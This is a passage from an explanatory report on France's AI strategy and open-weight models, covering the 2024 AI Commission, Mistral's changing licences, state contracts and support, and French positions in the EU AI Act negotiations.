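# France's national AI strategy and open-source and open-weight AI

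## What "open" means and what the 2024 AI Commission recommended

France has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018, under which the state funds research, computing power and training, and buys AI tools for its own services. French governments have also repeatedly spoken in favour of AI models that anyone can download, use and adapt. They argue that such models keep the market open to newcomers, make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers and let outsiders check how the technology behaves. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) sets out this argument in detail. The government set up the commission (the AI Commission), a panel of experts, in September 2023, and it could only advise.

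A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model becomes good at predicting the next fragment of a text. The developer cannot take back a copy of the trained weights, and whoever holds one can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further on new material (fine-tuning).

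The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can change the model, raise the price or cut customers off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and the code. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system, and can get the code and the information about the data needed to do so. People often call a model "open source" when it is only open-weight.

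In *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024), the CNIL, France's data protection authority, makes a central point of how loosely developers use the phrase "open source". Free software has a settled meaning based on four freedoms: to run a program, study its source code, modify it and pass on copies. The CNIL found no clear definition for open-source AI. Developers generally publish the weights under that label, with or without the source code. To classify these practices, the CNIL borrowed a scheme from Liesenfeld and colleagues (2023), who had compared language models on three sets of criteria: which parts a developer releases, how well it documents them, and how outsiders can access the model.

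Compared in this way, models called "open" differ fundamentally in what they offer. The CNIL suspected some developers of using the word as advertising, though it allowed that a small company or a research team may lack the money to do everything on the list. Developers seldom publish the data from people rating a model's answers, because those ratings are expensive to collect. They usually publish a blog post instead of a peer-reviewed paper, and those who fine-tune someone else's model rarely document the original.

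The AI Commission described a "gradient" of openness. To reuse and share a system, people must be able to download its code and weights and have a permissive licence. To inspect or modify it properly, they also need the right tools and some knowledge of the training techniques and data. In the Commission's examples, Google's PaLM 2 was at the closed end, and OpenAI's GPT-4 offered only limited access, through an API. Meta's Llama 2 could be downloaded, and its licence allowed commercial use except in services with more than 700 million users.

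The CNIL set out similar levels of openness for finding bias. With the weights alone, an outsider can test a model for bias in specific cases. With the training data as well, the outsider can check whether the data are representative. Tracing a bias back to the way people collected or labelled the material also requires the developer to document how it built the dataset. When a French minister defends open models because they allow public scrutiny, the strength of that argument therefore depends largely on how much data and documentation developers release with the weights.

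### Who makes French AI policy

President Emmanuel Macron sets the direction of the strategy, which he launched, and he announced its third phase in February 2025. The prime minister leads the government that funds it. In June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised a further €655 million, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). Anne Le Hénanff, a minister delegate attached to the economy ministry, is responsible for AI and digital affairs. She answered senators' questions about the government's plans on 4 November 2026, according to Justine Molierac's *Souveraineté et emplois* (2026). Other ministries run their own AI projects.

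A national AI coordinator works under the ministers. Two ministers and the head of France 2030, the state's large investment plan, appointed the engineer Guillaume Avrin to the post in January 2023 (Gouvernement, 2023). He held it until June 2025, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*. The deputy Antoine Valentin dated the departure to July 2025 in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government from July 2026. Valentin wrote that a successor arrived only in March 2026 and that nobody steered the strategy in the meantime. He cited the state auditors' report of November 2025, but that report predates the successor's arrival, so the March 2026 date is Valentin's own claim.

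The Cour des comptes' audit, *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), criticises the steering of the policy as complex in both of its first two phases. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the state set aside €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced, and it had used 35% of that by the end of June 2025. The sums announced in French AI policy are therefore a poor guide to how much money anyone received.

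Several bodies advise or scrutinise but do not make decisions. One is the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique, whose co-chair, Anne Bouverot, also co-chaired the AI Commission. Another is OPECST, the science and technology office that the two houses of parliament share.

### The case for openness

The AI Commission discussed openness in section 1.9 of its report, where it asked whether AI should stay in the hands of a few players. It noted that a Google team published the research paper behind today's language models in 2017 and that OpenAI's founders set out to advance open research, yet by 2024 neither company was releasing its models openly. Meta and the French start-up Mistral had opted for what the Commission called a partial opening. In China, Alibaba and 01.AI were still publishing models, but Baidu had stopped.

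The Commission then compared AI with software. Most of the world's servers run on Linux, an open-source operating system, and commercial products such as Gmail and Outlook contain open-source parts without being open themselves. AI is different, in the Commission's view, because the risks could be larger and openness comes in degrees. It judged that open foundation models (large general models that others adapt) add no significant risk compared with closed ones. It then set out the benefits in a single dense paragraph, with uneven support.

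The Commission wrote that transparency makes a model easier for third parties to evaluate and attracts a community that improves and secures it. It cited no study, but the claim is plausible, since researchers can run tests on downloaded weights that an API does not permit. On the Commission's own gradient of openness, however, proper inspection requires more than weights, so the full benefit comes only from models whose developers also disclose their data and methods. Meta and Mistral, the two Western developers the Commission named as opening their models, had opened them only in part.

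Open models are also easier to customise, and the Commission expected this to help AI spread. It did cite a source for this claim, a 2023 working paper by Jeffrey Ding on China's capacity to diffuse new technology through its economy. The paper gives some reason to think diffusion matters for national power, but it is little evidence that publishing weights leads to diffusion.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's environmental argument is that developers who can start from an existing foundation model don't each need to train their own. The Commission gives no figure for this saving, and the next section of its report somewhat weakens the argument. It estimated that for a service like ChatGPT, with more than ten million daily users, answering queries uses more energy within a few weeks than training did. Sharing a trained model therefore saves only the smaller part of the energy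 a popular service uses.

The Commission cared most about competition. It argued that openness lowers barriers to entry and that countries that contribute more to open source create more and better start-ups, citing a 2023 article by Wright and colleagues in *Research Policy*. It also pointed to companies such as MongoDB, Hugging Face and Confluent, which built their strategies around open source and make their money in other ways. But the article concerns software, which a newcomer can write with little more than a laptop. An open-weight model spares a start-up the cost of training, but the start-up still has to pay for the chips that run it.

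The CNIL broadly favoured open models but was more guarded on this point. It cited a 2021 European Commission study of open-source software and hardware, which found effects on growth and employment but warned that the boost to innovation might be limited to the creation of start-ups and might not show in the wider economy. The CNIL replied that GDP may be the wrong measure, citing the economist Philippe Aghion, the AI Commission's other co-chair. It also repeated a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission about companies that open their models first and close them later. A developer can collect improvements from outside contributors on one version of a model and then keep the better versions to itself.

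The start-up argument stems from a worry about market concentration. The AI Commission reported that one American company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips on which developers train models. Three American companies had captured 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud computing and were bundling their cloud services with American AI tools. Open models give customers a choice of model and so weaken any one developer's hold, but they do not reduce concentration in chips or data centres. The Commission looked to European competition law and public investment to address those.

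The Commission discussed sovereignty in the preceding section, 1.8, where it explained why France could not simply use other people's AI. Models absorb the culture of their training data, and 93% of the data for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from English-language texts. Sensitive sectors such as defence and energy need to know how a model works before they rely on it. Subscriptions to foreign tools also add to a digital trade deficit that was already at least €22 billion in 2019.

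Openness helps with some of these. A ministry that downloads weights can run the model on its own servers and train it further on French texts. But it could do the same with an American or Chinese open-weight model, and the Commission listed Meta and Alibaba among the companies publishing them. The trade argument is a reason to favour French suppliers whether their models are open or closed. Being able to run a model independently and having a national industry that makes models are separate aims. French speeches often mention them together, but a policy can serve one without the other.

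Recommendation 4 of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission called for a strategy to support the open AI ecosystem internationally, by backing the use and development of open systems and the capacity of third parties to inspect and evaluate them. The Commission said contributors need legal certainty, so that a volunteer who improves a model does not become liable for what a company later does with it. They also need rich data, which are scarce, and components that no firm will pay to publish, such as adaptations of models to rare languages. The Commission added that public money should go to parts that require little capital or do not interest the private sector, which seems to rule out the state paying for a large open model of its own.

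In its closing table, the Commission priced its plan at €27 billion over five years but gave Recommendation 4 no budget. It put €35 million towards a related system to connect AI developers with the holders of cultural data, €15 million towards evaluation, which is also related, and €7.7 billion towards semiconductors. Two ministries are to lead the strategy in Recommendation 4, but unless other budget lines pay for it, it is more a statement of attitude than a programme.

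The Commission expected open, partly open and closed systems to coexist, with some proprietary products containing open parts. It did not oppose closed models, but it wanted people to choose open ones for their quality.

### Who sat on the Commission

The panel had fifteen members, including its two co-chairs. One member was Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, which had made its name by publishing model weights. Another was Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and who later figured in the argument over the EU's AI Act. A third was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the largest Western publisher of open weights. Critics say that people with a commercial stake in open models helped write official advice that the state should support such models.

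The French Artificial Intelligence Commission describes how it worked in its chapter on method. The government appointed members in a personal capacity, for their expertise. They met weekly, heard outside experts and stakeholders in some 600 hearings, and debated their differences openly in plenary sessions. The Commission also stated that it reached its conclusions independently of the executive and legislature.

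That last assurance doesn't address the main complaint, which was about the experts' independence from companies, not from ministers or parliamentarians. The chapter includes nothing on independence from companies. It lists the members without their employers and describes no rule for members to step aside when a subject involved their business. It also calls the recommendations a "majority consensus" to which members gave their general approval, so a reader cannot tell who pressed for Recommendation 4 or who had doubts.

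There are also reasons to doubt that Mistral's interest shaped the recommendation on openness. The panel included a trade unionist, a law professor and Joëlle Barral of Google, which the report describes as no longer publishing its models openly. The report put the cost of that recommendation at zero. Either the proposal to invest €3.6 billion in digital companies and their customers or the one to spend €2.6 billion promoting AI tools in the economy, with a preference for European ones, would have been worth far more to Mistral. The CNIL, which has no models to sell, arrived at a similar list of benefits, although it took part of that list from public statements by Mistral and Hugging Face.

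The case for openness in section 1.9 relies more on the panel's authority than on the sources it cites. A conflict of interest weakens that authority, though people with an interest in the outcome can still be right.

### What became of Recommendation 4

On 26 March 2024, about two weeks after the Commission delivered its report to the president, its co-chairs appeared before OPECST and the Senate's foresight delegation. OPECST's transcript, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), shows that the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, opened by asking whether France should develop open or closed models. Bouverot then picked out seven of the 25 recommendations as especially important. These covered training, an investment fund, computing power, personal data, culture, working conditions for researchers and global governance, but not the open ecosystem.

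Four parliamentarians were already working on an inquiry for the same office, OPECST, at the request of both houses, and OPECST published the report in November 2024. The inquiry covered AI as a whole and was not a formal reply to the AI Commission. OPECST returned to the subject in April 2026 with a public hearing on new developments and their uses, *Où va l’IA ?* (2026).

The Commission had asked for a new strategy by the middle of 2024, but ministers did not produce one until 6 February 2025. That strategy, the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (2025), sets four priorities: computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy AI. It praises France's "unique" open-source ecosystem and names Mistral, Hugging Face, the company probabl, and scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. But it does not mention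 Recommendation 4 or set out a strategy for open models.

Parts of the recommendation appear in the document under other headings. The government had launched INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, the month before. The culture ministry was running Compar:IA, a site where the public compares language models' answers and votes on them. It hoped to gather 100,000 votes in 2025 as a dataset on how people judge the models. PARTAGES, a €6.9 million project with 20 hospitals and ten research teams, was to produce a language model for French medicine and many open-source outputs. This is close to what the Commission meant by components that the market will not supply.

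Ministers' guidance on purchasing was vague enough to let officials buy either open or closed models. The state would favour mature products already on the market and also encourage "digital commons", shared resources that public bodies can reuse. In research, it would fund a few ambitious projects and seek a balance between proprietary solutions and pooling. The Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle named competitive French champions as the goal.

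Later commitments rely on the word "sovereign" rather than "open". On 10 September 2026, Le Hénanff and David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, signed a pact with the French software and cybersecurity industry. The pact is meant to speed up the state's use of "sovereign" solutions, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. A closed model from a French company could count as sovereign, while an open-weight model from abroad might not.

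## State support for Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Kyutai

People most often associate French open AI with Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Kyutai, and the state has treated each differently. It has invested in Mistral, which sells language models, and is also a customer of the company. It lent a public supercomputer to a project led by Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share models. The president has endorsed Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory, but private donors fund its work.

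### Mistral's licences

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. Five months later they released Mistral 7B, a small model with about seven billion weights, under Apache 2.0. This standard software licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices. In December they released a larger model under the same licence. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* presented it as the strongest open-weight model with a permissive licence.

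Mistral AI explained its reasons for releasing open models in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It argued that customers who run a model on their own machines can keep their data private and control what the model may say, and that public institutions can audit it for flaws. The post also announced proprietary models for paying customers, who would receive the weights and code privately.

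It has since used at least six sets of terms, often several at once:

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed: sold through an API, with private copies by arrangement |
| May 2024 | Codestral | Non-Production License: public weights, but no commercial use without a separate agreement |
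| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Research licence with similar limits |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | Modified MIT licence: no rights for companies above a revenue limit |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT licence, with exceptions for companies with large revenue |
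| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral's own licence: free unless the user sells model hosting |

Mistral AI's most criticised change came on 26 February 2024, when its *Au Large* (2024) introduced Mistral Large, the company's best model, without public weights and named Microsoft's cloud service Azure as its first distributor. Microsoft described a multi-year partnership that would also give Mistral computing power. Microsoft was investing €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024).

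Microsoft was already the main investor in OpenAI, and French ministers had been presenting Mistral as Europe's alternative to such companies. The ministers had also just spent months in Brussels arguing for lighter rules on models such as Mistral's. The European Commission said it would examine Microsoft's deal with Mistral. Britain's competition authority also examined it, and decided in May 2024 that it had no grounds for a merger investigation.

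Microsoft's investment was too small to give it control of Mistral. The partnership did not make Mistral a closed company either, and it released the weights of another model under the Apache 2.0 license that April. Still, for nearly two years no business could freely use Mistral's most capable model. The company kept that model for paying customers, even though its supporters had defended it in the name of openness.

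Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 on 2 December 2025, moving away from its research-only licence. Chinese developers were already releasing strong models under permissive licences, which probably made a research-only licence hard to justify. In March 2026, Mistral released Small 4 under Apache 2.0 as well and affirmed its continuing commitment to open AI (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026).

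Mistral released Medium 3.5 six weeks later. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* called its licence a break with Apache 2.0, though Mistral had already used a similar licence for Devstral 2, a coding model. The new terms made the Medium line more open, because the earlier Medium 3 had no public weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes the licence as an "open-source license" with exceptions for companies with large revenue.

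Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Devstral 2, contains a severe exception of this kind. It grants no rights to the model, or to anything built on it, to anyone whose employer took in more than $20 million worldwide in the previous month. They must buy a licence or use Mistral's own service. A licence like this is not open source in the strict sense, which requires that anyone be allowed to use the model. The limit would hardly affect a university laboratory, but France's large industrial groups would all exceed it. Large 4's terms exclude a narrower group, companies that sell model hosting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, judged those terms more generous than many had feared.

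### How open Mistral Large 3 is

Large 3 has none of these restrictions, so it best shows what Mistral means by openness. It has 675 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. Mistral published both the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version trained to follow instructions. A compressed copy runs on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 or H100 chips (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025), which a ministry or a mid-sized company could afford.

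The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded academic project, checks what developers disclose. Its entry *Mistral Large 3* (2026) confirms that both sets of weights and the Apache 2.0 licence are public. It records no training code, scientific paper or datasheet, and no information on the data for either stage of training. The entry also contains two errors that do not affect this main finding. It reports finding nothing on hardware, although Mistral's announcement specifies 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and its link for the model card leads to another company's model.

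Mistral advertised Large 3 as offering "the transparency and control of open-source models". It does give users control, since they can run the model, alter it and build a product on it without asking anyone, but it offers little transparency. Outsiders can test the model's answers for bias, but without the training data they cannot make the fuller checks that the CNIL described or find out whose texts Mistral used. On the gradient of openness that the AI Commission described, Large 3 is much more open to use and reuse than to inspection.

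### What the state gave Mistral

Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took part in Mistral's first funding round in June 2023. Mistral named it again as an investor in September 2025 but did not give the size of its share. Private investors put in far more. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025, and a year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion (Landauro and Howcroft, 2026, *Mistral valorisé à environ €21 mds après une levée de fonds*). Samsung led that round. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) asked how French the company still was, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors.

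Public computing time played a small part in Mistral AI's development. When the company released Mistral 7B, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy partly funded by the EU. It has otherwise rented computing power or, more recently, built its own.

Public contracts are a more substantial form of support. In February 2025 the state employment agency, France Travail, adopted Mistral's models for a writing assistant and a tool that helps advisers deal with job applicants, according to Euronews (2025). In March 2025 the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with Mistral, as the Ministère des Armées announced. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. It lets the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission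 use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

The best-documented contract covers the civil service. DINUM, the state's digital directorate, agreed with Mistral to test the company's models in government tools until June 2026. The economy ministry joined through an agreement signed on 13 November 2025. That agreement, Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), states that the trial concerns Mistral's "proprietary models". DINUM was to supply a chatbot running on the commercial Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The French company Outscale would host it on dedicated machines under SecNumCloud, the state's security label for cloud services. The ministry capped its contribution at €129,849.19. The results were to guide purchases from mid-2026.

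DINUM distributed 10,000 licences for the Assistant, an AI tool for public employees, between December 2025 and June 2026, according to DITP's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reported that the government then decided to extend the tool to a million of the state's 2.6 million employees, at an expected cost of about €700,000. That is less than one euro per employee, which can hardly cover the full cost of running the service for long.

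This support does not amount to a large subsidy. IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by three state inspectorates, lists the administration's AI commitments between 2023 and 2025 as €8.7 million by DINUM, €26.2 million by government departments and €18.7 million by France Travail. Even if all of this money had gone to Mistral, which it did not, the total would be under 2% of what the company raised from investors in September 2026.

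Political promotion may have been worth more to Mistral than the state's financial support. In a television interview in February 2025, President Macron urged viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes how he made the company a standard-bearer for French innovation. A president's recommendation costs the treasury nothing and shows foreign investors and cautious ministries that the state backs the company. Macron was promoting a French product, and Mistral's best model at the time was not free for commercial use.

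### Hugging Face and BLOOM

Three Frenchmen, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. They soon found that other developers cared more about the software behind it. The company now runs a website where developers share model weights, datasets and documentation, and it publishes free programming tools for working with them. It earns money from hosting and business customers. Whoever uploads a model chooses its licence, so the site hosts both strictly open models and models licensed only for research. Mistral and its Chinese competitors distribute their weights there.

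Hugging Face has a large Paris office, but it is an American company, and the investors who valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023 included Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The French state's main contribution was computing time. In 2021 and 2022 the company coordinated BigScience, a project in which more than a thousand volunteer researchers from many countries built a language model called BLOOM. They trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that belongs to the French public research system, using 384 Nvidia chips for nearly four months. Hugging Face estimated that the public grant was worth €3 million.

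BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages, some of which commercial developers had largely ignored. BigScience published the weights, the training code, a detailed account of the data and part of the data itself. BLOOM is still not open source in the strict sense, because its licence bans a list of uses, including giving medical advice. Mistral later released Large 3 for any use but kept secret how it made the model.

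BLOOM did not last as a product because smaller models overtook it within a year, but it is the clearest case of the state paying for openness itself. Researchers can use Jean Zay free of charge if they agree to publish their results. In this case, the free access went to an international group led by an American company and did not produce a national champion.

### Kyutai

Kyutai is a non-profit research laboratory in Paris. Xavier Niel, founder of the telecoms group Iliad, launched it in November 2023 with Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping company CMA CGM, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They announced a budget of nearly €300 million, including €100 million each from Niel's and Saadé's companies. All three men had also invested in Mistral's first round. Kyutai hired researchers from Meta and Google and promised to publish its work.

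Kyutai has released most of its work openly. Its best-known model, Moshi, holds spoken conversations and can listen while it talks, whereas earlier voice assistants had to wait for the speaker to finish. Kyutai released Moshi's weights in September 2024, along with the code and a long technical paper, under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use and requires only credit. It followed with Hibiki, a speech translator, in early 2025, and then Helium 1, a small language model for the EU's 24 official languages, with the tools used to prepare its data. Kyutai has made exceptions, such as withholding the part of one speech model that copies a person's voice, to prevent people from using it to clone voices without consent.

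Macron endorsed Kyutai in a recorded message at its launch, but the donors provided its founding budget. So when French officials cite the laboratory as part of the country's open ecosystem, they are mostly taking credit for private donations. The three donors were also among the investors in Gradium, a company that some of Kyutai's researchers started in December 2025 to sell voice models.

### Public money for shared tools

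The state's longest-running support for open AI has gone to scikit-learn, a free software library that programmers use for everyday machine-learning tasks, such as sorting records into groups or predicting a number from past data. Researchers at Inria, the national computer science institute, have led its development since 2010. State funding paid many of their salaries, and Inria later helped to found the company probabl to look after the library. Its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose.

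In June 2023 Macron announced about €40 million for "digital commons" in generative AI, with openness as a condition of the grants. One grant went to a consortium that included Mistral, the national library and the national broadcasting archive. Another went to OpenLLM-France, whose members trained a model called Lucie on Jean Zay and published its training data as well as its weights. This makes Lucie far closer to strict open source than any Mistral model. Linagora, the company leading the project, put a chatbot version online in January 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users shared its absurd answers about cows' eggs. Lucie was a small research model with hardly any training in conversation, so its failure is little evidence about the merits of openness. But it left ministers without a public success comparable to Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat.

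Openness had no such role in the larger announcement of June 2026. According to Maddyness, Prime Minister Lecornu's €655 million is to support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, technology companies and strategic industries. The list does not include publishing weights, code or data, though some of the money may still go to open projects, particularly in research. The earlier budget, for the strategy's second phase, was similar. The Cour des comptes lists four headings: higher education and research, generative AI, low-energy AI built into devices, and adoption by companies.

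Lecornu gave a different reason for spending: "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers" (Landauro, 2026, *France to invest €655 million in AI*). The US government had just cut off non-American users' access to Fable, a powerful model made by the American company Anthropic. Lecornu warned against depending on partners who could turn off access, and announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would end its contract with the American data company Palantir.

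### French ownership or openness

Critics of this record argue that the state backs French ownership and mentions openness when the two coincide. DINUM's choice of models supports this view. From 2023 its engineers built Albert, an assistant for public servants, on open-weight models, including Llama from the American company Meta. Two years later DINUM turned to Medium 3, a proprietary model from the French company Mistral, although a 2016 law tells public bodies to encourage free software. Quality may explain part of the switch, since a commercial model with a supplier behind it is easier to offer to thousands of people. But the official guidance is about origin. The foreword to DINUM's 2026 guide for public servants says that the state provides "French and European tools", and DINUM's *L'Assistant* describes the chatbot as sovereign.

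In June 2026 the armed forces minister declared military AI an essential security interest, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). EU law lets governments invoke such interests to set aside the usual competitive tendering rules, which makes it easier to choose a French supplier, however it licenses its models.

BLOOM, scikit-learn and Lucie count against the criticism, because in each case the state paid for work that foreigners could use for free. They show that the state will fund openness in research, although it has not required openness when buying AI for its own use.

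Defenders of open models, responding to the same fear of being cut off, reply that anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the supplier goes bankrupt or falls under foreign control. Downloading also helps when a supplier replaces a model. Medium 3.5 came out in April 2026, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) already marks it as deprecated and directs customers to Large 4. Customers who have the weights can keep using Medium 3.5 even after those who rent it have to move.

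This is a good argument for open weights, and the Fable episode strengthened it. But the buyer still needs chips and engineers to keep the system running, and its copy slowly falls behind newer models. Some licences also restrict who may run the model. The argument applies equally to American and Chinese weights, which is more awkward for the government. A closed French model on French servers protects the state against the US government, but leaves it dependent on Mistral, a company with a growing number of foreign shareholders.

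DINUM's trial covered Mistral's Medium 3 "or higher". Mistral chose to publish the weights of Medium 3.5 in April 2026, so the state may already be using a model it could keep. The economy ministry's agreement neither required Mistral to publish the weights nor gave the state a right to keep them after the trial. Such a right would not have been unusual, since Mistral has offered private copies of its closed models to customers with sensitive needs since February 2024.

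## Open models in French diplomacy, from the EU AI Act to the Paris summit

French governments have advocated for open models abroad as well as at home. They did so first in negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which binds every developer who offers models in Europe, and later at summits and ministerial meetings that produced non-binding texts.

### The joint paper of November 2023

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act based a company's duties on how its AI would be used. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have strict duties, while one selling a spam filter would have almost none. The kind of model behind ChatGPT can do both jobs and many others, so in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to also put duties on the developers of these "foundation models", which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister,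 thought the Parliament's position "excessive", according to AI Business' *France*. He wanted Europe to develop its own chatbots rather than have foreign ones set up there.

On 18 November, near the end of the AI Act negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, an informal document setting out their position. The paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), places the risks of AI "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The three governments therefore opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

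Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document with information such as the model's size, intended use, limits and test results for bias and security. A new governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers who broke the code, and the body would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers kept breaking the transparency rules, governments could add them after a period of observation and a study of what had gone wrong.

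Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), called these commitments voluntary but binding, which is hard to make sense of. In practice, developers would have had to publish the card but, for some time, would have faced no penalty for failing to do so.

The three governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which would have placed heavier duties on the most powerful models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they had already distanced themselves from the plans of the Spanish government, which was chairing the talks among member states. Their objection to the two-tier approach is a little surprising, because in 2023 the upper tier would have covered OpenAI and probably no European company, but France may have expected Mistral to reach that tier later.

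The non-paper does not mention open-source models. The word "openness" appears once, in a phrase about competition in digital markets. Under the proposal, neither OpenAI's closed models nor Mistral's open ones would have faced binding rules.

French leaders argued for openness in speeches instead. On 17 November, the day before the non-paper circulated, Macron told a start-up event in Paris by video that the EU should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The same day, at the conference where Xavier Niel unveiled Kyutai, Barrot backed open models, saying they stimulate innovation, and Macron said he wanted open source "to be a French force". Both remarks come from Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* (2023), a promotional account by a cloud company that Niel owns.

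### Mistral's part in the French position

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which was then seven months old, argued in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023) that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people write malware in it. The comparison supports the French position less strongly than it appears to, because a capable model may write malware on request, while someone using C has to know how to write it.

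Cédric O, the former digital minister who had become Mistral's adviser and shareholder, ran the company's relations with the EU. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In October 2023, French, German and Italian officials met people from the industry.

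Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, makes the fullest case against Mistral. It contends that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha used their access to ministers to turn a commercial interest into the policy of two governments. Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department within about two months of the company's founding. They also dined with Macron at the Élysée alongside representatives of another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the state announce something based on it the next. Cédric O had also changed his mind since 2022, when he said as a minister that "we need more regulation", even if that meant Europe had different rules from the United States.

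In the Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly made the accusation directly to the government, saying that "Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position" in an attempt to weaken the bill, according to PYMNTS.

The accusation grew louder in February 2024, when Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Mistral had done the "dirty work" of the large American companies, whose own lobbying had eased off towards the end of the talks. Green members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious but isn't proof that the two companies coordinated, and Mistral, as a small developer, had its own reasons to dislike the Parliament's version.

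In March 2024 the deputy Mireille Clapot asked the government what it thought of Mistral's deal with Microsoft and the company's "renunciation" of open source. Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs, replied in the National Assembly that Mistral had combined open and commercial models from the start. She welcomed a young French company's partnership with Microsoft and said Mistral's plan to sell through many channels would reduce the risk of economic concentration.

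Macron had already given the government's main defence, which addressed the policy rather than who had inspired it. In Toulouse on 11 December 2023, two days after negotiators agreed on the Act, he called the new rules "not a good idea" and warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, as Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) reported. In a passage quoted in French Tech Journal's *French Tech News* (2023), he mentioned Mistral's new funding of almost €400 million alongside the Act and complained that on foundation models "we will regulate much more than the others". He wanted the EU to review the law regularly and revise it if Europe lost its pioneers.

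Macron never hid that Mistral's prospects mattered to him. The critics have good evidence of access and some evidence of influence, but helping French AI companies had been national policy since 2018, and the government might well have taken this position without O. The position could also be right regardless of who lobbied for it. *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, published by the French think tank IRIS, favoured flexible regulation even though it argued that the Microsoft deal had ended hopes of an independent open-source AI in Europe.

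### Open models under the AI Act

Negotiators reached a deal after 36 hours of talks, and all 27 member states, France included, approved the text in February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory called it a victory for the companies, since most of the Parliament's binding duties had been removed. Mensch called the final version "perfectly manageable for us". But France lost on two points of the joint paper: the remaining duties are legal obligations backed by fines, and there are two tiers.

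In the lower tier, Article 53 of the Act gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

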